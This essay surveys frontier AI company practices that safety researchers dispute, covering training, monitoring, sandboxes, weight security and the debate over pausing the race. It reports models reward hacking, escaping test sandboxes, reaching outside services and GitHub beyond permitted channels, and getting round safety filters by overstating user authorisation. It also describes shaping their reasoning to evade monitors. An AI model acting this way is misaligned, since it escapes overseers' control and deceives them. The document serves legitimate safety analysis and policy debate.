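# Practices at frontier AI companies that safety researchers want stopped

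## How frontier models are trained, used inside companies and released

Frontier AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Safety researchers, former employees and outside evaluators object to some of these companies' practices, which they consider especially dangerous. Their objections drew wide public attention in 2026, after several incidents in which models acted against their instructions. Most of the disputed practices occur at stages customers never see, so the argument is hard to follow without knowing roughly how a company makes a model and what it does with the model before release.

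Claude Mythos 5.1 is a convenient example because Anthropic released it in September 2026 with a safety report of about 200 pages, the *System Card* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes more fully what a model can access at each stage of its development and use. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff) and external deployment (release), and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

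### Training

Training begins with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text across a very large collection of documents. For Mythos 5.1, the collection combined public internet pages, public and private datasets, and text produced by other models. Pre-training produces weights, the numbers that make up the model, and anyone who copies them can run it. During pre-training, the model processes the text the company supplies and takes no actions, and only the company's staff have access to the model.

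Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Typical tasks are solving maths problems with known answers and writing programs that have to pass a set of tests.

Scores of this kind have flaws, and a model can earn a high score by exploiting them instead of doing the task. This is called reward hacking. For example, a model told to repair a program until it passes its tests might rewrite the tests so that the broken program passes.

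Frontier models usually write out some reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. A model asked whether 91 is a prime number might first write that 7 times 13 makes 91, and then answer no. Developers generally leave the style of this reasoning alone. As The Information explains, training encourages whatever chain of thought leads to correct answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper on reading such reasoning for safety purposes, points out that because training shapes the reasoning only through its contribution to a good final answer, the reasoning may reveal things that the scoring punishes in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave.

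Much of the training now concerns agents, which are models that take actions with tools, such as running code or browsing, over many steps and with little supervision. For example, Anthropic says that Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, spent more than a week on genomics research with only high-level human input. It assembled data on millions of cells from 138 animal species and trained its own machine learning model to compare them.

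Agents need tools during training, and developers usually limit what those tools can reach by running the agent in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep the model from affecting anything outside it. For example, an agent in a sandbox might be able to edit and run files on one simulated computer but not open a web page. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and puts several barriers around them, because it says it cannot yet rely on the models to behave well. It tightened these arrangements after some of its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

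Companies supplement the sandbox with monitoring, in which automated systems read a model's reasoning and actions and flag anything suspicious. An agent in training performs too many operations for people to check one by one. A Japanese news report on OpenAI's document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes a case from September 20, 2026. An agent on a training task sent questions to a chatbot outside OpenAI's systems that it should not have been able to reach. The monitor caught this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the work went on for another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It now has a central control that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

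How well monitoring works depends on the model as well as the monitor. A model that writes in its chain of thought that it will cheat is easier to oversee than one that cheats and leaves this out. Researchers call this property monitorability, and OpenAI measures it during training and before deployment.

### Testing

Anthropic takes snapshots of a model at various points in training. It also has a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, which lets testers find out what the model could do if it refused nothing. Anthropic itself ran most of the tests on Mythos 5.1. It also brought in outside evaluators, including METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous capabilities in AI, and considered their findings when deciding whether to launch the model.

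Outside evaluators do not always test the same model that the public gets. Zvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR tested an early version of the successor, Mythos 5.2, that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Testing a stronger version probably errs on the side of caution about what the released model can do, but it is less reassuring about how that model will behave.

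Companies judge the results against their safety frameworks, which are published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such rules. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight described conditions under which they would halt development. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability in an area such as biology or cybersecurity must have sufficient safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

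Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell between two of its own thresholds: the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. The company held this judgment "with some uncertainty" and kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous model.

Hardly anyone disputes that companies should test models before release. Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts from AI companies, universities and civil society for *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), and 98% of the 51 who replied agreed that developers should assess risks before deployment and let third parties audit their models. People disagree about who should do the testing, what should happen after a bad result, and how much a company may do with a model in the meantime.

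### Use by the company's own staff

Before a model is released to the public, employees use it for real work outside the sandbox. At OpenAI, it can reach the internet, the company's internal Slack messages, its source code and its computing infrastructure. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk because the model's actions can directly affect the systems the company uses to develop and run its products. Before this internal use, a model has to pass tests of its alignment and monitorability. Some of these tests replay records of earlier coding work to check what the new model does in the same situations.

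The work that staff give models also makes internal use riskier. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude writes more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. A model used internally therefore helps build the next one, and errors or sabotage could carry over into its successor.

One OpenAI model showed a small case of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or uses means that its developers did not intend. OpenAI had told the model to work only through Slack, but it found a way to post on public pages of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* reports that OpenAI paused internal use of the model after this and similar incidents. OpenAI then built new monitoring, replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, and judged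 everything the monitoring missed to be of low severity before putting the model back to work.

Anthropic found milder versions of the same thing in Mythos 5.1. While monitoring internal use, it caught the model working around safety filters, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and the model seemed to be trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. Both facts are somewhat reassuring, but even a rate that low can add up to many cases when a whole company uses a model every day.

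People outside the company see very little of this stage. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires the largest developers to report regularly on the risks of internal use, but Transformer notes that they file these reports privately and that the law sets no minimum standard for the contents. In November 2026 OpenAI voluntarily opened some access, announcing in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other outside groups would examine its models and safeguards from within. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors may see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and the monitoring systems, among other things, depending on what each assessment needs.

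### Public release

Anthropic released its September model in two forms with identical weights. Claude Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has filters that block certain requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these filters for individuals and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Users now largely decide what the model can access, and may let it browse the web, edit their files or operate their computers. Outsiders can now study its behaviour at scale, though Anthropic keeps the weights.

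The system card is the safety report that a company publishes with a new model, and it is the public's main source of information about the earlier stages. Companies can be candid in it about a model's faults. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and that an outside tester saw it exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic also found the model unusually good at controlling what appears in its own reasoning, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. But the card has little more than a page on training.

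The successor, Mythos 5.2, came about ten weeks later, with some evidence of improvement. Anthropic had run its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and a model could solve most of them only by escaping. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 21% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which makes it harder to tell how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

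### The five disputed practices

Five practices in this sequence attract most of the objections.

1. Companies reward models, by design or by accident, for how their chain of thought looks, which may teach the models to keep signs of misbehaviour out of it.
2. Companies run unreleased models internally with weaker safeguards than the public versions have.
3. Companies let models do a growing share of the research and programming that produces more capable models.
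4. Companies release models with flaws they already know about and expect to fix them later.
5. Companies write their own safety rules, sometimes loosen them, and report on their own compliance.

Critics object to many practices, but these five recur in published lists of requests, resignation statements and outside assessments. AI Lab Watch's *What AI companies should do* asks companies to guard against models that subvert safety measures during internal use, and to submit their risk assessments to external auditors. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an outside assessment, criticizes Anthropic for letting the scoring depend on the chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes for one model, which was at least the second such accident. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from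 the companies' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, recommends that developers, other things equal, avoid training reasoning to "look nice". The campaign site *Do not accept* lists broken safety commitments, including Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause development it could not make safe.

The resignation statements tend to be broader. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 after earlier work at OpenAI, wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". According to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), his main worry was that AI systems are improving very fast while nobody yet knows how to control them safely. That worry applies to letting models build their successors, but it is at least as much a complaint about the race as a whole.

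### What to ask for, and from whom

Some people who share these worries want companies to stop particular practices but would let them keep building more capable models. Others think the race itself is the danger and want the companies to slow down or stop. The companies mostly propose to continue with stronger safeguards. In an essay of late November 2026, summarised in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, with proof of sufficient safeguards before each new threshold of capability.

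Any of these requests can be made to one company or to all of them at once. AI Lab Watch lists only steps that it says a responsible company should take alone, because the gain in safety is worth the loss in competitiveness. It adds that companies acting together could accept greater sacrifices. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar distinction when he called for a slowdown in September 2026. According to WYSO, he said Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators whatever its rivals did, but that the slowdown itself was a matter for companies and governments together. Staff at several AI companies had also appealed to government in July, signing a statement that, according to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, asked the US to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

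A single company can probably keep the chain of thought out of the scoring without losing much. But if it halted training for a long time, its rivals might carry on and it could lose its place among the leaders. OpenAI says its own pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it paused without knowing whether other companies held themselves to comparable standards.

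## The case for stopping particular practices

People who want companies to stop particular practices think that these practices add a lot of risk and that companies would lose little by dropping them. In their view, a responsible company should do so even if none of its rivals do. Letting the training score depend on the chain of thought is a typical example.

The argument rests on few assumptions. Stopping these practices requires no treaty or new law, and people can support it whether they put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% or 50%. The argument also applies to a company that feels it has to stay in the race. Someone who believes that less careful people would take the lead if their company dropped out has no reason to let that company be careless. But the argument depends on having some way to tell which proposed changes are both important and easy to make.

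### The 2023 survey

The expert survey *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* was an early attempt to find common ground. In April and May 2023, Schuett and colleagues sent 92 experts 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do. The 51 who replied rated each statement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and typically took 11 minutes to complete the survey.

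In a survey by Schuett and colleagues, a majority of respondents supported 49 of 50 safety practices for AI companies, and average support was 85%. Seven practices had 98% support, including tests for dangerous capabilities, monitoring of how people use a system, and red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Respondents from AI companies agreed more strongly on average than those from universities or civil society, but they may not have been typical of their companies because Schuett and colleagues chose people for their knowledge of AI safety and governance.

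This agreement shows little about priorities, because nobody asked the respondents to rank the practices, estimate their costs or choose between them. Respondents can easily agree with 50 proposals, but a company may only have the time and money for ten. The lowest scores are more informative. Avoiding sudden jumps in capability drew the most disagreement, at 16%, and notifying other companies had the lowest average score. Letting companies scrutinise each other also scored low. All three could affect a company's position against its rivals, so support seems to have been somewhat weaker for practices that involved competition. More respondents still favoured these practices than opposed them.

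### Zach Stein-Perlman's list

When Zach Stein-Perlman wrote the AI Lab Watch list in October 2024, he considered how much the requests would demand of companies, and included only ones that each seemed worth meeting on its own. Some would take almost no effort, such as letting staff discuss AI risk in public, apart from confidential information, and having leaders describe a plausible worst case and say how likely they think it is. Preparing for a model that schemes, meaning one that acts safe while secretly undermining safety measures to gain power, would take real work. Stein-Perlman wants companies to test their monitoring on the assumption that the model is scheming. He says a company that catches a model scheming should tell everyone, and either pause the model's use or switch off the riskier uses and watch the rest more closely.

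Several requests apply only once models reach a certain level of ability. For example, a company should be ready to present its risk assessments to outside auditors by the time AI can triple the speed of its research and development. This way the company does not pay for a safeguard long before it needs one, but somebody has to notice in time that the models have reached that level.

Nearly all the survey's respondents wanted outside auditing. Stein-Perlman wants it too, but is unsure the request is worth the burden, because outside accountability may do little good if only one company accepts it. Stein-Perlman also calls the list incomplete and mostly leaves out the reasoning, so readers have to take many of its judgments about these trade-offs on trust. The request with the most detailed figures is to protect model weights from theft.

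### Protecting model weights from theft

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the trained model without paying for the training. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent for every 750 words or so, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the research organisation RAND. The thief could also run the model without its developer's safeguards, as ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) points out.

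RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways an attacker could obtain a model's weights, from bribing an employee to an armed break-in. It then defined five security levels by the kinds of attackers each should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights stored only on servers, not on staff computers |
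| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connections |

RAND estimated that an amateur attacker might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a weakness in a model's machine learning software, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance.

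Companies can reach SL3. When RAND published the study in May 2024, it recommended several measures that companies could put in place within a year but mostly had not, such as giving fewer people access to the weights and keeping all copies on a few monitored systems. In *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), RAND divides SL3 into 262 controls, which it says a company can introduce in six to twelve months.

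SL5 is much harder. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) plans for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft standard keeps the weights in a sealed-off part of a network that has no outside connection, and each sealed-off part must be inside a single building. It also physically limits how fast data can leave, which works because weights are very large. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the line out carries 1 megabyte a second, copying them takes about 23 days, even for an intruder who has got past every other defence.

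A company cannot add all this quickly. It has to construct its buildings to the right standard and request new security features for chips early, because chip makers need years to develop them. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote a study of security at US data centres, warned in TIME's *Exclusive Report* that dozens of sites might prove impossible to upgrade. The Effective Altruism Forum post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* suggests that SL5 could take five years of research and development. A task force that includes Thiergart and colleagues, as well as security staff from the AI companies, wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

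Stein-Perlman also asks for readiness but sets an earlier date. Before 2027, a company should be able to switch to extreme security within about three months, though it does not have to work that way yet. The date is 2027 because AI that enormously speeds up AI research could plausibly appear that year. The switch also must not be so expensive, or slow research so much, that the company would never make it. As a rough maximum, Stein-Perlman suggests $10 billion to set up, $10 billion a year to run and a 75% slowdown in research. At that maximum, the company would spend $20 billion in the first year and make three months' worth of progress.

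Few companies would accept such a slowdown while their rivals carried on, but the request is only for readiness. A company could instead promise not to build a very dangerous model until it can protect the weights. Stein-Perlman worries that a company that had not prepared its data centres by the time it could build such a model would have to either go ahead unsafely or pause while less scrupulous rivals continued.

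Security also matters to people who want AI progress to slow down. If rivals can steal a company's newest model and use it to speed up their own research, the company cannot slow down without losing its lead, and governments cannot limit who has such models. Many of the same defences would help against a misaligned model that tried to copy itself out of the company. Thiergart and colleagues regard such a model as a kind of insider threat.

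The companies are far from SL5. In December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Anthropic had already admitted much the same in its August risk report, a periodic assessment of the catastrophic risks from its models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) says that Anthropic considered its security insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers using advanced techniques, and that Anthropic added that no leading developer had reached the level required.

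Both companies say they take the problem seriously. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it uses several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic said that defending the strongest models against states requires more investment and co-operation with government. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work, according to Ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli report. The report also notes that there is no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models. InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude из-за риска бесконтрольного саморазвития* (2026), a Russian-language summary of an essay by Dario Amodei, puts the number of staff moved at more than 100 and says that Anthropic had fixed over 18,000 vulnerabilities. Six weeks is a real sacrifice in a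 close race, but it is much less than the nine months a year that a company would lose under Stein-Perlman's maximum.

The reformers' argument works well for SL3. Most of the measures RAND recommended in 2024 are at that level or below, and companies could have introduced them within a year. More than two years later, neither company seems to fully meet SL3. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do "a lot more" and that the law should require them to.

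It works less well for SL5. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that private firms cannot reach that level alone, because they would need secure sites and help against foreign spies that only a government can provide. It also argues that the market gives companies too little reason to pay for this security, since much of the benefit goes to the rest of society. And a company that protected its weights perfectly could still lose its research methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them.

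### Lessons from aviation and nuclear power

David Robinson thinks OpenAI's whole way of working needs to change. He resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years at the company, where he led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that AI companies should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with careful planning and several layers of protection.

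In an NPR interview, published as WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson gave the example of an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and might tick the wrong box before a flight. Aviation has enough fail-safes that one such mistake should not cause a disaster. Robinson said that AI companies do not yet have comparable fail-safes, and that government could make them an expectation.

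Extra layers of protection help because several things then have to go wrong at once. Suppose an automated monitor misses one dangerous action in 100, and a human reviewer, working separately, does too. Together they miss only one in 10,000. But each layer has to work, and when an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot in September 2026, it kept working for hours even though the monitor and the human reviewer both responded quickly. OpenAI now has a much faster way to cut a model off, but a nuclear plant would have needed a fast shutdown system before it first started up.

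Robinson objects to this habit of fixing problems as they appear. OpenAI releases models in steps and learns from their use, which it calls iterative deployment. Robinson thinks this worked well for chatbots but is too risky for agents that act in the world.

One part of the remedy is to hire people who have worked on safety in other high-risk industries. Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making planes fly safely or keeping reactors from melting down. Companies could hire such people without slowing their research much, though following their advice might slow it a good deal. In his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI as calling the core of this criticism "substantial and correct". The company's official reply conceded less. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, OpenAI said that it was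 working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* notes that older industries such as aviation and nuclear power learned many of their lessons from accidents, which killed thousands of people. Robinson argues that an irreversible loss of control over AI would do much more harm than any single meltdown. If so, AI companies can copy the safety methods that came out of those accidents, but they cannot safely rely on accidents to reveal the flaws in their own systems.

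### Joe Benton's demands

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026 to join METR. Two weeks later, in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) called on the public to demand more openness. Benton argued that companies should disclose how fast their models' capabilities are growing and how close they are to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Benton also called for stricter rules requiring companies to report safety incidents and near misses, and for minimum standards for their safety frameworks, with independent assessors checking compliance.

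Reports of near misses would be especially useful if Robinson is right that AI should learn from aviation. They can expose the same weaknesses as a disaster without the harm, and other companies can then check their own systems for those weaknesses.

Benton expects less than Stein-Perlman does from companies acting alone. Benton argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, because falling behind is too damaging. The slow progress on SL3 fits this account, since it suggests that a company in a hurry can neglect even affordable measures. Benton therefore appeals to the public rather than to the companies' sense of responsibility.

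Benton's aims go beyond openness. Benton thinks that even holding AI progress at its present pace, instead of the much faster pace companies want, could be a win. This would take political will, which Benton doubts will appear while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening at the frontier. It would also take legal protection, because companies that agreed to hold back together could currently face antitrust claims.

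### Would these fixes work on much stronger models?

Mowshowitz agrees with Robinson's proposals but thinks they come too late. He writes that companies needed them six months earlier, and that they will not be enough for the models of six months later, let alone for superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

This is a serious objection because layers of protection work best when they fail independently. Unlike the tired mechanic, a sufficiently capable model might study the other checks to find a mistake that will get past all of them. If it learned which actions both the monitor and the human reviewer tend to overlook, whatever got past one would usually get past the other. The two together could then miss nearly one dangerous action in 100, instead of one in 10,000.

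Robinson accepts much of this. In the NPR interview, he asked what happens once AI is better at getting out of a sandbox than people are at keeping it in. He said people would then have to rely on the AI wanting to do the right thing, and he does not think anyone knows how to ensure that it will. He thinks alignment, the problem of getting AI to act as people intend, requires new science rather than better engineering.

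Robinson therefore asks for that new science before companies build systems significantly more capable than today's. This is a much bigger request than hiring safety engineers. If the science took five years, a company that agreed would have to hold its models at roughly their present level for that long, whatever its rivals did, which would be close to a halt.

The argument in Stein-Perlman's list leads to a similar conclusion. Stein-Perlman expects even SL5 security to be too weak soon after AI can speed up research enormously, because the weights would then be valuable enough to attract attacks on an unprecedented scale. The best plan Stein-Perlman has heard of for that period is to spend five to ten years ensuring that AI able to replace top human scientists is trustworthy, before anyone builds something vastly more intelligent. The US government would have to enforce the wait, since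 no company could impose it on the others.

The easy reforms probably cannot make much stronger models safe. They are still worth making, because today's models already get out of test environments, and a company that needs hours to stop one agent is poorly prepared to handle a more capable one. Some of them, especially better security and more disclosure, would also make a later slowdown easier to arrange. But a company might make the easy reforms and then use them to justify continuing to build stronger models at full speed.

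## The case for stopping the race itself

People who want the race to stop think the dangerous practice is building ever stronger models quickly and in competition. They believe a company could avoid scoring its models' chain of thought, secure their weights and hire dozens of airline safety engineers, and still be heading towards a system that nobody can control. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI safety, sees the main division among people who worry about AI as one between those who would race to superintelligence "safely" and those who would not race.

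The argument has four steps:

1. Nobody knows how to align systems much smarter than people.
2. Companies are nonetheless trying to reach recursive self-improvement, which could produce such systems quickly.
3. Competition makes each company invest less in safety than it otherwise would.
4. Better procedures therefore cannot make the course safe.

Some alignment researchers support the first claim. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", as Nolan reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). These methods depend on telling good behaviour from bad, which gets harder as models improve. A model that recognises a test can behave well just for the test, and a much smarter system could produce work that no person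 can check.

The companies are also moving fast. OpenAI told reporters in September 2026 that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model at the time. Training started on August 28, the month after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #194*, many people shortened their forecasts after METR reported in November on how much AI speeds up AI research, though he thinks some of them overreacted.

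The evidence about competition is more mixed. Marks says companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" rivals. But Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He worried that it would later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". The companies' slow progress on protecting model weights is firmer evidence.

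The conclusion is the easiest part to dispute, because sandboxes, monitoring and audits can give researchers more time, which they might use to learn how to align stronger models. So the argument holds only if companies are likely to build systems much smarter than people before anyone has learned to align them. In that case, good procedures would make accidents rarer but would not prevent the most serious one.

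### Coxon's resignation

Coxon brought this argument to a mass audience when he announced on September 8, 2026, that he was leaving Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years on pre-training research, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

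He wrote that many people at OpenAI have not taken in what is at stake for civilisation, while those at Anthropic have, but believe that nobody else will act responsibly and that they must get there first. Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* quotes him as calling this "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He thought anyone trying to solve alignment in a hurry should first be extraordinarily confident that there is no better way.

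Coxon's description of OpenAI does not fit everyone there. Two days earlier, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" once one considers the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Coxon called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it is under, not fake, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out.

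Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there would have vested, so his behaviour is hard to explain as hype meant to raise the companies' valuations and attract regulation that favours them, which is how critics often dismiss such warnings. He does still have equity in OpenAI. He was probably sincere, but he offered little new evidence about the risk itself. He rejects the label "whistleblower" for much the same reason, saying in Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* that he was only repeating in public what researchers discuss in private.

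### Hubinger's estimate

One of those researchers promptly agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to solve the problem.

Hubinger also thinks the risk from present models is low. Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes him as saying he worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which is happening faster than Anthropic expected. These views are consistent, because today's models can break into a company's servers but probably cannot take over the world. A good safety record with them is weak evidence about the systems Hubinger fears, so a company cannot answer the case for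 stopping just by showing that its current models are safe.

The 10% is a personal estimate, and nobody can measure the probability of something like this. The Next Web notes that many serious researchers put it far lower, some at effectively zero. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome. The typical answer rose to 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI.

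The case for stopping does not depend on an estimate as high as Hubinger's. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. But someone who thinks the chance is effectively zero has little reason to accept the argument, and someone who accepts the 1% figure might still want to continue if they think stopping would let a more reckless company take the lead.

### Bengio's letter

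Hubinger shares much of Coxon's view of the danger and has stayed at Anthropic. Yoshua Bengio, whose research on deep learning helped make today's models possible, thinks people in that position should leave. He addressed his open letter of October 8, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work.

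Bengio writes that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, until ChatGPT made this impossible. He concedes that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he thinks their safety work is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

He also rejects the usual reasons for racing, that the United States must reach recursive self-improvement before China and that each company must get there before less moral rivals. He answers that no country or company is prepared to build AI safely. This is a good answer if any winner would lose control of the result, but a weaker one if a careful winner would have a substantially better chance of keeping control than a careless one.

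Bengio wants people to join efforts such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. He therefore has an interest in persuading safety researchers to move, but he can also offer some of them a way to continue their work.

### Do safety staff reduce the danger or lend it cover?

Some critics have gone further than Bengio. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* warns that companies use alignment work to market themselves as safety-conscious and so avoid stricter rules. It adds that skilled engineers who join out of concern for safety may help scale the technology instead. Others fear that insiders gradually adopt their employer's outlook. One remedy suggested in *Selling out to AI companies is bad*, an online exchange from April 2025, is for people to commit publicly,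 before they join, to the conditions under which they would quit.

A reply in the same exchange lists what people inside a company can do: steer it at a critical time, do well-funded safety research, influence colleagues and warn governments. Some of this work is hard to do anywhere else. For example, Joe Carlsmith, who had studied the risks of advanced AI at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character, as he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025).

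Sounding the alarm is a less convincing reason to join. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that companies will reserve the most important information for senior staff, especially as the stakes rise, and that a whistleblower gets only one chance. A new recruit is unlikely to see more than worried employees already do.

Insiders can also lose their jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who had worked on monitoring its models. They said they were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and that it does not fire people for raising concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. Either way, OpenAI removed three people from its monitoring work less than three months after its models escaped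 a test environment.

Staff do have influence as a group. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on careers and global risks, argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* (Wiblin) that pressure from staff and outsiders has achieved a lot for modest effort, partly because companies fear their staff will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. This supports both leaving and staying, since the threat to leave is credible only if some people do leave, but it stops working once everyone who might make it has gone.

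The writer Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes telling all worried employees to quit. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander argues that a pause probably will not happen, and that much of humanity's hope then depends on having careful people inside the companies. In his view, a campaign to make them leave would sacrifice that hope to improve the odds of a pause.

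The case for careful staff to leave AI companies is much stronger for people who think alignment is nearly hopeless under race conditions, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a global pause has a 10% chance of happening and would give humanity a 95% chance of survival. If the race continues, suppose the chance of survival is 70% with careful staff inside the companies and 60% without them. Their departure would then have to raise the chance of a pause from 10% to about 36% to keep humanity's overall chance of survival the same. If alignment is so hard that the chances of surviving a continued race are only 20% with them and 10% without them, their departure would only have to raise the chance of a pause to about 21%.

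Mowshowitz replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop, and that quitting while raising the alarm obviously works. His best example is Coxon's resignation. Within days, the leaders of rival companies agreed it was time to slow down. But the summer's incidents had already alarmed many people in the industry, so a resignation at a calmer time might achieve less. The agreement also had limits. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters the same month that more investment in safety would let the company "continue to progress model capability a lot".

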